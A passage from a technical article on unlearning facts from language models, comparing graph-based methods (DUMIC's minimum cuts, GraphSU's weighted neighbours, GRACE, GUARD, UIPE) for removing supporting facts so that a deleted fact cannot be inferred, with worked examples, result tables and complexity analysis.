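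### Whether confidence is the right price

A model's confidence in a fact is a poor measure of how much people would miss it. In the example, Molly's tie to Ginny has a weight of 0.7, however often people ask about it. The weight also doesn't account for what else depends on the fact. Cutting Ginny's ties to her parents blocks the inference through them that she is Ron's sister, but it also blocks the same inference for her five other brothers.

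There is a better case for using confidence to measure how hard a fact is to remove. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, trained small models on 10,000 invented biographies, showing them some ten times as often as others, and then used gradient ascent to remove people's employers. The models stopped answering questions about either group, but the smallest model was still about 20 percentage points better at completing the frequent biographies. If models are more confident of facts they have seen often, a cut weighted toward low-confidence facts will tend to include facts that training can remove.

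Even so, confidence may not show how deeply a fact is encoded, because a model can answer questions about two facts equally well and still encode one more deeply. Before unlearning, Krishnan and colleagues' models answered questions about frequent and rare biographies almost equally well, at around 80%.

In practice, the edge weights may not matter much, because DUMIC has already discarded facts in which the model has low confidence. The loosest filter that Wang and colleagues consider, an entropy of 1 bit, requires a probability of at least 0.5 for the correct answer. Every edge weight is therefore between 0.5 and 1, so two facts never have a lower total weight than one. Three facts at 0.6 have a lower total than two at 0.95, but the minimum-weight cut never contains more than twice as many facts as the smallest cut. At an entropy of 0.5 bits, every edge weight is at least 0.89, and the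 weights do little more than break ties between cuts of the same size.

No experiment has compared these weights with equal weights, or with weights based on how often people use a fact. The minimum cut algorithm works with any positive weights, so testing this would not require a new method.

### Routes that support nothing

DUMIC checks each path separately and then merges the surviving paths into one graph, where pieces of different paths can join into new paths. Suppose the target fact is that Daniel has lived in Leeds, and the model links him to Leeds through a letting company called Brill.

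| Symbol | Fact | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | Daniel founded Brill | 0.6 |
| $b$ | Brill began in its founder's home in Leeds | 0.9 |
| $c$ | Daniel rents a flat from Brill | 0.9 |
| $d$ | All of Brill's flats are in Leeds | 0.6 |

Facts $a$ and $b$ together support the target, and so do $c$ and $d$, but the mixed pairs do not. Founding a company with flats in Leeds does not mean living there, and neither does renting from a company that someone else may have started there. Deleting $a$ and $d$ would therefore protect the target at a cost of 1.2. But the merged graph would still contain a route from Daniel to Brill through $c$ and on to Leeds through $b$, and a cut has to break every route. The minimum cut deletes either $a$ and $c$ or $b$ and $d$, at a cost of 1.5.

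This error is safe for the person who made the request, since cutting all routes also breaks the real paths, but the model loses knowledge it could have kept. The error has many chances to occur in large subgraphs. Wei and colleagues found some with 50 to 100 facts and several relations between the same two entities.

In *Resilience for Regular Path Queries*, Amarilli, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2024) studied how hard it is to break only the paths whose relations follow a given pattern. If the pattern only fixes which relations may come first, which may come last and which may follow which, a minimum cut on a modified graph still solves the problem. For Daniel, the modified graph would split Brill into two nodes, one between $a$ and $b$ and the other between $c$ and $d$. Splitting fails when two valid paths share a fact in the middle, because it would duplicate that fact even though the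 developer only has to delete it once. Amarilli and colleagues prove that this case is NP-hard.

The merged graph can also contain paths longer than the search allowed. Long paths are weak evidence, so a developer might want to cut only those up to a given length. That problem is also NP-hard, even when the length is four, according to *Length-Bounded Cuts* (2019).

Although the general problem is hard, an instance with 20 verified paths for a target is usually quick to solve. A developer can use the integer program from the deletion-propagation literature, with one constraint for each verified path and none for other routes.

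### Evidence that lies off the path

Some evidence for a target doesn't form a path from the target's subject to its object. Suppose the target is that Max speaks English, and the supporting path consists of the facts that Max lives in the United Kingdom and that English is spoken there. Deleting the second fact breaks the path. But most people who live in the United Kingdom speak English, so knowing where Max lives is still enough for a good guess.

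*SAFRAN* (2021) describes AnyBURL, a program that learns both kinds of rule from a knowledge graph. Its cyclic rules require a path between the two entities, while its acyclic rules do not. *Neural Multi-Hop Reasoning With Logical Rules on Biomedical Knowledge Graphs* (2021) reports how well AnyBURL predicted missing facts in FB15k-237, a benchmark graph about films, sports, music and people. The program ranked the right answer first 29.2% of the time with cyclic rules alone, and 35.4% of the time when short acyclic rules were added. Cyclic rules alone could thus make most of the program's correct predictions, but a method that only cuts paths leaves the evidence that acyclic rules use in the graph.

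The shape of a graph can also reveal facts. In *Link Inference Attack on Privacy-Preserving Knowledge Graphs*, Bouguerra, Harrouche and colleagues (2026) hid the genres of 30% of the films in the same benchmark and trained a classifier on the films whose genres remained visible. The classifier used how many connections each film and genre had, how often each appeared in particular relations, and how much their neighbours overlapped, but not their names. It ranked a correct genre first for 74% of the films with hidden genres.

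Popular genres probably helped, since a film often has several genres and any correct one counted. The success rate was 92% for the quarter of films with the most popular genres and 43% for the quarter with the least popular. The attack failed completely for a relation with only 122 facts in the whole graph. The attacker also needs many known examples of the hidden relation, so the result is more relevant to removing some facts of a common kind than to removing one unusual fact. Bouguerra and colleagues attacked a published graph, but someone could apply the same method to a list of facts drawn from a model.

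The model may not need any linking facts either. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) warns that models can answer multi-hop questions from words that often occur together, including parts of a name. In the Weasley example, Ron and Ginny still share a surname after the cut, so the model could still infer that they are related.

### Paths the search missed

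A minimum cut breaks only the paths in the graph it is computed on. If the search missed a path through Fred, a brother of both Ron and Ginny, deleting the parents' ties to Ginny would leave that path intact, and the target could still be inferred.

A supporting path that the search missed is more likely to survive a cut than deletion of the whole subgraph, because a cut deletes as little as possible. A missed path often shares a fact with a path that the search found. Deleting the whole subgraph always removes that shared fact, but a cut may break the found path at a different fact and leave the missed path intact.

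This may be one reason the cut did less well on Gemma, where the search found about half as many paths as the reference graph contained, compared with about four fifths as many on Qwen. It cannot be the only reason, since target-only unlearning was also less effective on Gemma.

Asking the model more questions may not find everything it knows. *Inside-Out* (2025) compared the knowledge in three models' outputs with the knowledge in their internal states, and found 40% more on average in the internal states. DUMIC uses intermediate layers, but this recovers only some of the hidden knowledge.

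A developer could search the model again after training, cut whatever paths remain, and repeat. Alternatively, the developer could require every known path to lose two facts instead of one, by changing the 1 in the integer program's constraint to a 2. In the Weasley example, that would delete all four supporting facts. It would also break any missed path that uses one of them, but not the path through Fred.

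## Giving related examples graded weights

A cut sorts facts into those to delete and those to keep. GraphSU, the method in *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models*, instead gives each related item a forgetting weight between 0 and 1. It also uses a different kind of graph, in which each node is a training example (a question with its answer) and each edge measures how much one example may help someone recover the content of another. Building this graph requires the training examples, which a company has if it trained the model on its own records. Someone removing facts that a model learned from the web usually doesn't have them.

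The GraphSU researchers begin with an ideal they cannot compute. Let $M(f)$ measure how easily someone can recover the target from model $f$. The support that training example $j$ gives the target is

$$\Delta_j = M(f)-M(f^{(-j)}),$$

where $f^{(-j)}$ is the same model trained without that example. The ideal forget set contains the requested examples, called seeds, and every other example whose $\Delta_j$ reaches a small threshold. Finding it would take one retraining per example, so GraphSU estimates it from similarities.

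Even the ideal would miss facts that can stand in for each other. In the Weasley example, removing one parent's tie to Ginny leaves the path through the other parent intact, so $\Delta_j$ may be near zero for each tie. A cut avoids this problem because it has to break every path.

### Five measures of similarity

GraphSU compares two examples in five ways and adds up the results:

$$\tilde w_{ij}=0.7\,s^{\text{ent}}_{ij}+0.5\,s^{\text{rel}}_{ij}+0.5\,s^{\text{val}}_{ij}+1.0\,s^{\text{sem}}_{ij}+0.7\,s^{\text{grad}}_{ij}.$$

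Each score lies between 0 and 1, and the edge weight $w_{ij}$ is the sum or 1, whichever is smaller.

The first three scores compare the entities, relations and values (the objects of the facts) in the two examples. GPT-4.1 extracts the triples, and the program merges aliases and inverse relations. Each score is the number of items the examples share divided by the number of distinct items across the two. If one example mentions Camila and Wyatt and the other mentions Camila and Xavier, they share one of three people, so the entity score is 1/3.

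The fourth score measures how similar two examples are in meaning. A separate model turns each example into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. GraphSU replaces negative values with 0.

The fifth compares gradients in the same way. GraphSU takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's final internal state for each word of the answer and averages them. This takes less compute than using the gradient with respect to all the parameters, but captures less information. For each word, the gradient is $W^\top(p-y)$, where $p$ is the model's predicted probabilities, $y$ marks the correct word, and $W$ is the matrix that turns the internal state into word scores. Two examples therefore score highly when the model makes similar errors on similar words, which is weak evidence that the model stores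 the two facts in the same parameters.

The five coefficients add up to 3.4, so a pair that scores 0.3 on every measure already reaches the maximum edge weight. Above that level, a loosely related example gets the same weight as a near copy.

### Spreading scores from the seeds

The next step finds examples that are close to the seeds, including those connected only through other examples. GraphSU first divides each edge weight by the total weight of the edges at node $i$:

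$$P_{ij}=\frac{w_{ij}}{\sum_k w_{ik}}.$$

It then updates a vector of scores $r$ until the scores settle:

$$r^{(k+1)}=(1-\rho)P^\top r^{(k)}+\rho s.$$

The vector $s$ divides a total of 1 equally among the seeds, and $\rho$ is the restart probability. At each step, a random walk on the graph jumps back to a random seed with probability $\rho$, and otherwise follows an edge chosen in proportion to its weight. An example's score is the share of time the walk spends there in the long run. MAGE, the method of Li and colleagues, also builds a weighted graph, but uses it to write new training examples instead of scoring existing ones.

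Suppose that a seed $S$ is linked to $A$ with weight 0.8, that $A$ is linked to $B$ with weight 0.4, and that $\rho$ is 0.5. From $S$, the walker can only go to $A$. From $A$, the walker returns to $S$ two thirds of the time and goes on to $B$ one third of the time. The final scores satisfy

$$r_S=\tfrac12+\tfrac13 r_A,\qquad r_A=\tfrac12(r_S+r_B),\qquad r_B=\tfrac16 r_A,$$

which gives 0.611 for $S$, 0.333 for $A$ and 0.056 for $B$. Without restarts, the long-run scores would be 0.333, 0.5 and 0.167, and $A$ would outrank the seed just because it has more connections.

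GraphSU then selects either every example whose score reaches a threshold $\eta$ or a fixed number of the highest-scoring examples. Seeds get a forgetting weight of 1. A selected neighbour gets

$$\omega_i=c\left(\frac{r_i}{r_{\max}}\right)^{\gamma},$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest score among the selected neighbours, $c$ is a cap, and $\gamma$ controls how quickly the weight falls with the score. With a cap of 0.35 and an exponent of 1, $A$ gets a weight of 0.35 and $B$ gets $0.35/6\approx0.058$. All other examples get 0.

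These weights are relative. If both edges in the example were ten times weaker, no score would change, and $A$ would still get 0.35. By this formula, the highest-scoring neighbour always gets the full cap, even if nothing in the training data is closely related to the target. When the number of neighbours is fixed, GraphSU also selects that many examples even if fewer are relevant.

The weights enter the training loss as follows:

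$$\sum_i\left[\omega_i\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(i)+\lambda_r\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(i)\right]+\lambda_{\text{KL}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}.$$

The forget loss lowers the probability of the target words and spreads the model's predictions over other words. When a whole answer must be deleted, it also pushes the model's internal representation of that answer away from the original. The retain loss trains the model on the words to be kept, and the last term keeps the model's other predictions close to the original ones. Training includes the neighbours only after an initial period on the seeds alone, which lasts 120 of 1,200 steps when whole answers are deleted.

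A weight of 0.35 makes each unlearning update on a fact about a third as strong as an update on a seed. How much the model forgets also depends on the length of training and the retain loss, so a weight of 0.35 does not mean that 35% of the fact is removed.

### Results with and without the graph

The researchers compared GraphSU with a seed-only version that uses the same loss but adds no neighbours. They used TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, and PISTOL, a benchmark of interconnected facts. Complete deletion removes a whole answer, entity deletion removes everything about a person under any of their names, and partial deletion removes one part of an answer and keeps the rest.

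The main measure, soft leakage, is the share of test prompts for which the model's answer is close in meaning to the deleted one. The table also gives perplexity on the retained examples, where 1 is perfect. A perplexity of 2 means the model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one half.

| Model, benchmark and deletion | Leakage, seeds only | Leakage, GraphSU | Perplexity, seeds only | Perplexity, GraphSU |
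|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-2 Medium, TOFU** | | | | |
| Complete | 93.25% | 46.83% | 2.61 | 3.27 |
| Entity | 96.25% | 54.60% | 4.40 | 4.94 |
| Partial | 100.00% | 81.67% | 7.90 | 1.91 |
| **GPT-2 Medium, PISTOL** | | | | |
| Complete | 56.33% | 6.83% | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| Entity | 26.33% | 4.67% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Partial | 41.39% | 29.17% | 1.22 | 1.19 |
| **Llama-3.2-3B, TOFU** | | | | |
| Complete | 93.67% | 13.33% | 1.05 | 1.96 |
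| Entity | 25.11% | 15.53% | 1.04 | 1.35 |
| Partial | 94.33% | 87.01% | 1.56 | 1.07 |

GraphSU leaked less in all nine comparisons. The reduction was largest for complete deletion and smallest for partial deletion on TOFU, where both models still leaked more than 80%. Only one other method leaked less than GraphSU in any of these settings. It leaked 38.13% on complete deletion with GPT-2 Medium, but its perplexity was 79.11.

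The researchers treat any perplexity up to 10 as acceptable, which is lenient. After complete deletion on Llama, perplexity on retained answers was 1.96 with GraphSU and 1.05 with the seeds only. The typical probability of a correct word in those answers was therefore about 0.51 with GraphSU and 0.95 with the seeds only.

The model's retained answers were also scored from 0 to 100 on how closely their wording matched the correct answers. On GPT-2 Medium and TOFU, GraphSU scored 42.41 after complete deletion, 59.11 after entity deletion and 55.14 after partial deletion, compared with seed-only scores of 39.07, 37.16 and 3.20. On retained examples close to the targets, GraphSU scored 32.77, 46.17 and 54.54, compared with 31.79, 34.69 and 0.83. The model's overall score before any unlearning was 72.55, so GraphSU still did considerable damage.

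The extra examples probably do not explain all of this. Complete deletion on TOFU used 184 seeds and 72 neighbours. Each neighbour's weight was capped at 0.35, so their combined weight was at most about 25, or 14% of the seeds' weight. That is a small addition to have halved the leakage. The scores after partial deletion are even harder to explain, because training a model to forget 40 more examples should not raise its retained score from 3.20 to 55.14.

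The seed-only model may be a weak baseline. In the complete-deletion test, GPT-2 Medium leaked 91.25% before unlearning and 93.25% after seed-only training, so by this measure, training directly on the targets removed nothing. The comparison is therefore not evidence that the model forgot the targets but people could still infer them from neighbouring facts. On PISTOL, gradient ascent left leakage at 100% and perplexity at 1.02 after complete deletion, which suggests that it barely changed the model.

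Each unlearning result comes from a single random seed, so it is unknown how much the results vary between runs. The advantage was also smaller, at about 13 percentage points, on questions that another model wrote independently. The researchers did not remove the five affinities one at a time or test other values for the coefficients, the restart probability or the number of neighbours. They also did not try 72 random neighbours, or the same 72 with equal weights. The results are therefore some evidence for adding neighbours, but not for using the graph to pick them or for grading their weights.

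### Errors in the extracted facts

A company may not want to send private records to GPT-4.1, so the researchers also tried extracting facts with Qwen2.5-3B, a small model that runs locally. It returned valid triples for 3,942 of 4,005 examples. The two extractors often split the same sentence into different triples, and in a check of 200 examples neither matched the reference triples closely. GraphSU still selected 68 of the same 72 neighbours.

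The researchers then corrupted 40% of the extracted facts that the graph used. When they chose these facts at random, 69 of the 72 selected neighbours stayed the same. When they corrupted the facts that mattered most to the graph, 66 stayed the same.

They take this as evidence that GraphSU tolerates errors, but it could equally mean that the extracted facts have little influence on the selection. If meaning and gradients determine most of the choice, a developer might get nearly the same neighbours without extracting any triples, and the knowledge graph would contribute little to the method. Removing the three fact-based scores would show which explanation is right.

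With the local extractor, leakage was 49.83%, close to the original 46.83%. The retained-answer score was 30.27, compared with 42.41 in the original run, even though the two runs shared all but four neighbours. The local run's results are from step 480, so some of the difference may come from when training stopped.

### Time and scale

Building the graph, which happens once for each set of training data, took about seven and a half minutes for 4,000 examples, not counting the fact extraction. Selecting the neighbours for a deletion request took 26 seconds on average, and updating GPT-2 Medium took about six or seven minutes. The full test for leakage took between 63 and 83 minutes.

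Larger collections would be harder to handle because the program compares every example with every other to find candidate edges. That takes about 8 million comparisons for 4,000 examples and 500 billion for a million. The researchers suggest approximate search, which finds most of the closest examples without making every comparison. GraphSU stores at most 30 edges per example, so the finished graph stays small.

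### Why similarity is not inference

The graph measures how similar two examples are, but an example can be similar to the target without helping anyone infer it. For the target "Camila's child is Wyatt", if every person named in an example counts as an entity, the three fact-based scores contribute the following amounts to the edge weight.

| Example | Entity | Relation | Value | Contribution | Helps to reveal the target? |
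|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xavier's child is Wyatt | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1.23 | Yes |
| Richard Perry's child is Reid Perry | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | No |
| Camila's year of birth is 1984 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 | No |
| Camila's husband is Xavier | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0.23 | Yes |

The marriage ranks last, although it is half of the supporting path. The meaning score may not correct this, because the sentence about the Perrys is worded exactly like the target. Diffusion could help, since the marriage is also linked to "Xavier's child is Wyatt" through Xavier, but it could just as easily raise the score of Xavier's job.

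DUMIC first checks that each path supports the target, because a connection alone does not establish this, as Wang and colleagues point out. Its cut then breaks every path that passes this check. GraphSU does not guarantee this, since it might give small weights to all the facts on a path and leave the model able to state each of them. But it can reach examples that form no path, such as a sentence that gives Wyatt's surname and school in the same words as a sentence about Camila. A developer could combine the two methods by giving full weight to the facts in the cut and small weights to other likely clues.

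Similarity between facts' parameter gradients has the same weakness. It can help predict which answers will change together, but not which fact implies which. In *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) edited facts in two models and measured how far the change spread to facts that should change with them. The spread was strongly correlated with the similarity between the facts' gradients (coefficient up to 0.85). But a fact and its negation also had very similar gradients. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen, the models completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria".

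### Choosing by meaning or by gradient

A related experiment compares two of GraphSU's components separately. In *GRACE*, Bushipaka, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026) started with a few examples of unwanted content and searched a large mixed collection for the rest. They hid 100 Harry Potter examples among about 15,000 general ones in one test, and 200 biosecurity examples among 20,000 medical ones in the other. They used a tenth of the hidden examples as the starting seeds.

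The paper that introduced GRACE compared it with selection by meaning and selection by gradient similarity. GRACE looks for a small group of examples whose gradients add up to roughly the average gradient of the seeds. Once it has picked an example, a near copy would add little to the sum, so it picks something different. GraphSU scores examples without such a check, so several of its neighbours may repeat one another. The table shows the share of hidden examples that each method found.

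| Selection method | Harry Potter, Llama-3.1-8B | Harry Potter, Qwen2.5-3B | Biosecurity, Llama-3.1-8B | Biosecurity, Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 47.7% | 47.7% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Gradient similarity | 28.9% | 15.6% | 61.7% | 81.1% |
| GRACE | 46.7% | 43.3% | 82.2% | 87.8% |

Weighting by meaning worked best for Harry Potter, whose vocabulary differs from that of the general examples. It worked worst for biosecurity, where the surrounding medical text uses similar words. Fixed coefficients of 1.0 for meaning and 0.7 for gradients are therefore unlikely to suit every collection.

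The choice of selector hardly affected forgetting. For each unlearning algorithm, average forgetting scores differed between selectors by at most 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though some selectors missed most of the hidden examples. Retained ability varied more. With one algorithm on Llama, its score was 0.21 when examples were selected by meaning, 0.30 by gradient similarity and 0.46 by GRACE. Much of this difference may come from the retain sets, which the three selectors also chose. When Bushipaka and colleagues replaced only GRACE's forget set with the one chosen by gradient similarity, the retained score fell by 0.02 in biosecurity and 0.03 for Harry Potter.

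The hidden examples shared a topic with the seeds, which is easier to detect than logical support. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence of how well either measure would find Camila's marriage.

### Lowering weights to protect other knowledge

GraphSU sets a neighbour's weight by its closeness to the seeds. Niu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *GUARD*, instead reduce the weight of any forget example whose removal is likely to damage retained knowledge. If $g_i$ is the gradient of forget example $i$ and $\bar g_R$ is the average gradient over the retain set, the weight is

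$$\omega_i=n\,\frac{e^{-a_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-a_j/\tau}},\qquad a_i=\langle \bar g_R,g_i\rangle,$$

where $n$ is the number of forget examples and $\tau$ controls how much the weights differ. The average weight is always 1. With two examples, one with $a_i=0$ and the other with $a_i=\tau$, the weights are 1.46 and 0.54.

When Niu and colleagues used gradient ascent to unlearn a tenth of TOFU, these weights raised the average probability of the retained answers from 0.06% to 17.5%, and wording overlap on those answers from 0.18 to 22.40 out of 100. The weights restored only part of the performance that the model had lost under plain gradient ascent.

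GUARD also lowers the weight of a fact that someone explicitly asked to have removed if it resembles retained facts. For a deletion request, it would be safer to keep the targets at full weight, as GraphSU does, and apply GUARD's formula only to the neighbours. A supporting fact may still get a low weight, because facts about one family tie often resemble facts about another.

### Extending the change in the parameters

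A developer who cannot list the related facts might try to remove them without any extra examples. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UIPE*, a different group from the one behind DUMIC, propose to unlearn the targets first and then move the parameters further in the same direction:

$$\theta_{\text{UIPE}}=\theta_{\text{original}}+(1+\alpha)\,(\theta_{\text{unlearned}}-\theta_{\text{original}}).$$

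They found that an $\alpha$ of 0.4 or 0.6 worked well. The idea is that related facts have similar gradients, so a change that removes the target fact also partly removes the related ones, and a larger change removes more.

Their motivating example is a patient, John, whose diabetes anyone can guess from his need for insulin. The researchers invented 12 people with ten private details each and wrote a related clue for every detail. They trained one copy of Llama-2-7B on both the details and the clues and another on only the details, then used gradient ascent on the details alone to remove them from both copies. Unlearning worked less well on the copy trained with the clues.

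The March 2025 preprint of *UIPE* includes a third copy, which learned both sets and then unlearned both. It forgot the details better than the copy that had unlearned only the details, and its general ability was about the same. This result is direct evidence for adding supporting facts to the forget set, but the published version omits it. The third copy also had twice as many examples to unlearn, so some of its advantage may come from the extra training.

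On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, extending the change made by gradient ascent lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on biology from 45.8% to 24.6%, about the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on MMLU, which tests general knowledge, fell only from 54.5% to 53.4%. Accuracy on cybersecurity fell from 20.2% to 10.8%, but both figures are below 25%, so the drop does not show that the model lost more knowledge. With the three other unlearning methods, average accuracy on the two subjects fell by only one to three percentage points. On TOFU, the benefit shrank as the number of authors to forget grew.

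UIPE cannot single out supporting facts. To a first approximation, multiplying the change by $1+\alpha$ multiplies its effect on every fact by the same factor, whether the fact supports the target or only resembles it. If unlearning the capital of France also weakens the model's knowledge of the capital of Spain, UIPE weakens both further. For a single step of gradient ascent, this is the same as using a higher learning rate. The researchers argue that a higher learning rate cannot replace their method over a full training run, because the gradient stops pointing towards the related facts once the model has forgotten the target.

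## Combining many targets in one forget set

A developer with a list of target facts can choose which supporting facts to delete for each target separately and pool them, or choose them for the whole list at once. Pooling is safe, because each target's cut breaks every path the search found for that target. But it can delete more than necessary, since several targets may rely on the same supporting fact.

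### Two of Ron's siblings

Suppose the list contains (Ron, sibling of, Ginny), as before, and also (Ron, sibling of, George). The model's confidence is 0.85 for Arthur's tie to George and 0.75 for Molly's tie to George. The other confidences stay the same, at 0.9 and 0.95 for Ron's ties to Arthur and Molly, and 0.8 and 0.7 for Ginny's. Each tie and its inverse count as one fact here.

The minimum cut that protects the Ginny target alone deletes both parents' ties to her, with a total weight of 1.5. For the George target alone, it deletes both parents' ties to him, with a total weight of 1.6. Combining these cuts deletes four facts with a total weight of 3.1. But all four supporting paths begin with one of Ron's ties to his parents, so deleting those two ties protects both targets.

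| Supporting facts deleted | Number | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Both parents' ties to Ginny and George (the pooled cuts) | 4 | 3.10 |
| Ron's tie to Molly, Arthur's ties to Ginny and George | 3 | 2.60 |
| Ron's tie to Arthur, Molly's ties to Ginny and George | 3 | 2.35 |
| Ron's ties to Arthur and Molly | 2 | 1.85 |

Deleting Ron's ties is the worst choice for either target alone and becomes the best only when the developer considers both targets together. This example is an illustration, not a result from DUMIC. DUMIC computes a separate cut for each target, so it would delete all four facts.

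The joint cut also blocks fewer inferences that are not on the list. There are seven Weasley children, so a model can infer 21 pairs of siblings from the facts about their parents. Deleting the facts about Ginny's and George's parents blocks 11 of these pairs, nine of which are not on the list. The joint cut deletes only the facts about Ron's parents and blocks six pairs, four of which are not on the list.

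The pooled cuts for $k$ targets weigh at most $k$ times as much as the best joint cut, because the joint cut protects every target and so weighs at least as much as any single target's minimum cut. This bound becomes less reassuring as the number of targets grows, since with a hundred targets it still allows the pooled cuts to weigh a hundred times as much as necessary.

### Targets that support each other

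If the model has learned that George and Ginny are siblings, it can deduce that Ron and Ginny are siblings from the fact that Ron and George are. But the fact about Ron and George is itself a target, so unlearning it blocks this deduction without adding another fact to the forget set.

A method that handles each target separately can miss this. DUMIC leaves a target out of its own subgraph, but its description does not mention leaving out the other targets on the list. Suppose Ron's tie to George is a listed target and the model's confidence in it is 0.95, while its confidence in George's tie to Ginny is 0.7. A cut computed for one target alone would break the path from Ron to Ginny at the fact with lower confidence, deleting George's tie to Ginny, which nobody asked to remove. The developer can prevent this by setting the weight of every listed target to zero before computing any cuts. If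 the company later refuses one of the requests, it has to compute the cuts again, because another target may have relied on that deletion.

The developer could go further by handling the targets one at a time and setting the weight of every fact already chosen to zero. This helps when the lowest-weight cuts overlap, but it doesn't find the two-fact solution for Ron. After the developer chooses Ginny's ties for the first target, George's ties still weigh less, at 1.6, than Ron's, at 1.85.

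### A fact that one request needs and another protects

If the retain set sampled around one target contains a fact that the developer has to delete for another target, the forget term lowers the probability of that answer while the retain term raises it.

*How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) tests an extreme case of this conflict on Llama-2-7B, using a version of TOFU whose retain data include paraphrases of the forget data. Unlearning was harder than in a version without the paraphrases. Even in the easier version, most methods removed little of the targeted knowledge without a similar loss of retained knowledge.

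Some of these conflicts are accidental, and a developer can avoid them by completing the forget set for the whole list before choosing any retain examples. Others are real, because the model needs the fact for another purpose. The developer can then give the protected fact a weight so high that the cut avoids it. If Ron's tie to Arthur has to stay, the total weight of the minimum joint cut in the example rises from 1.85 to 2.60. If Arthur's tie to Ginny has to stay as well, no cut can break the path through Arthur, and the company has to decide which request takes priority.

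The same conflict can affect measurements of local consistency. Wang and colleagues sample 30 facts near each target and exclude only that target's own supporting facts, so a fact that the developer deleted for one target can count as knowledge to keep for another. Many of their targets probably concern the same few characters, so some of the loss they report may be deliberate deletion.

### Why the joint problem is hard

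Computer scientists call the joint problem minimum multicut. The lecture notes *Cuts and Distances* define it on a graph with weighted edges and a list of node pairs, where the goal is to find the set of edges with the lowest total weight whose removal disconnects every pair. With one pair, this is the ordinary minimum cut problem, and with two pairs in an undirected graph, a fast exact method still exists. With three pairs, the problem is NP-hard, because it includes the NP-hard problem of separating three nodes from one another.

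Finding the best deletion is hard even in a very simple graph. Suppose the graph contains one company and its employees, and each target is the fact that two particular employees are colleagues. To protect a target, the developer has to delete the company's tie to one of the two people. The best deletion then removes the ties of the smallest group of employees that includes at least one person from every listed pair. This is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard, and it arises here even though every path has only two edges and every edge has the same weight.

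This difficulty does not arise in the common case where all the targets have the same subject, such as a list of facts Camila gives about herself. The developer can add an extra node to the graph and connect every target's object to it with an edge whose weight is too high for a minimum cut to include. An ordinary minimum cut between Camila and the extra node then separates her from all the objects at once. In the Weasley example, 0.9 can flow from Ron through Arthur and 0.95 through Molly, for a total of 1.85, so no joint cut can have a lower total weight.

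For other lists, there are fast algorithms that find a good cut but not always the best one. They begin by allowing partial deletions. Let $c_e$ be the cost of edge $e$ and $x_e$ the fraction of it to delete. The relaxed problem is

$$\min\sum_e c_e x_e\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{e\in P}x_e\ge 1\ \text{ for every path } P \text{ joining a listed pair},\qquad x_e\ge 0.$$

If we treat $x_e$ as the length of an edge, the constraint says that the two nodes of every pair must be at least 1 apart. An algorithm that Garg, Vazirani and Yannakakis devised in the 1990s turns these lengths into whole deletions. It starts at one node of a pair and takes all the nodes within some radius below one half, choosing the radius so that the edges leaving this region have little total weight compared with what lies inside. It then deletes those edges and repeats until no pair is connected.

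The resulting cut is at most $4\ln(k+1)$ times as large as the optimal one. For 100 targets, that is a factor of about 18, compared with 100 for pooling. For fewer than ten targets, pooling has the better guarantee. When the graph is a tree, as in the company example, other algorithms guarantee a factor of 2. For general graphs, no fast algorithm can guarantee any constant factor if the Unique Games Conjecture, an unproved assumption about the difficulty of certain problems, is true.

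These guarantees describe the worst case, and lists of realistic size may be much easier. The integer program for one target extends directly to many. It has one constraint for each verified path of any target, and each fact has a single variable that appears in the constraint for every path containing it. The program can handle supports from logical rules in the same way. For the 100 Harry Potter targets on Qwen3.5-27B, it would cover about 2,600 paths and 516 supporting facts, which is a small problem for a modern solver. The program would also avoid cutting routes that support nothing, which become more common as the developer merges more subgraphs.

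Wang and colleagues did not try joint selection, so it is unknown how much it would shrink the forget set. It could only reduce the number of supporting facts, which is 136 in their pooled set for Qwen, because the targets must be forgotten anyway.

### What happens as the list grows

In another experiment on Qwen3.5-27B, Wang and colleagues ranked the targets by how many supporting paths each had in the reference graph and unlearned the top 50, 100 or 200 together with their cuts. Average effectiveness over the five training methods fell from 0.991 to 0.915 and then 0.729. The size of the drop depended on the method. Between 50 and 200 targets, effectiveness fell only from 0.992 to 0.841 with plain gradient ascent, but from 0.996 to 0.485 with SimNPO.

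They suggest that the search may have found fewer of the supporting paths for the additional targets, and so left more of them outside the cuts. This is plausible, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of targets from the effect of the kind of target, because each larger list adds facts with fewer supporting paths. If the first 100 targets had kept their average of 0.915 in the longest run, the other 100 would have averaged 0.544. Alternatively, the longer list may have made all the targets harder to remove. Reporting the score of the same 50 targets in all three runs would help distinguish these explanations.

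Wei and colleagues also varied the number of targets, but they trained on the targets alone. They measured effectiveness by asking the model about the target directly and by having a judge try to infer it from the facts that remained. With 50 to 100 targets, Llama-3-8B kept most of its other knowledge, and unlearning looked much more effective on the direct test than on the judge's test. With longer lists, the gap narrowed, but only because training had begun to damage the supporting facts and everything else nearby. A small gap between the two tests is therefore a good sign only if the model has also kept its other knowledge.

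### Well-connected facts

A joint cut tends to include facts that lie on many paths, and these facts may be harder to remove. *How Data Inter-connectivity Shapes LLMs Unlearning* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the PISTOL benchmark to study this. The benchmark uses invented contracts between companies, and between companies and employees, with random strings of letters for names. Each contract is an edge in a graph and has 20 details, such as its signing date, which the model learns as questions and answers.

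They define the connectivity of a contract as the total number of contracts its two parties have signed, counting their shared contract once. In one graph, company A has eight contracts, company B has seven and company C has one. The contract between A and B therefore has a connectivity of 14, and the one between A and C has a connectivity of 8. The researchers removed each in turn and calculated a deviation score,

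$$100\sqrt{F^2+(1-K)^2},$$

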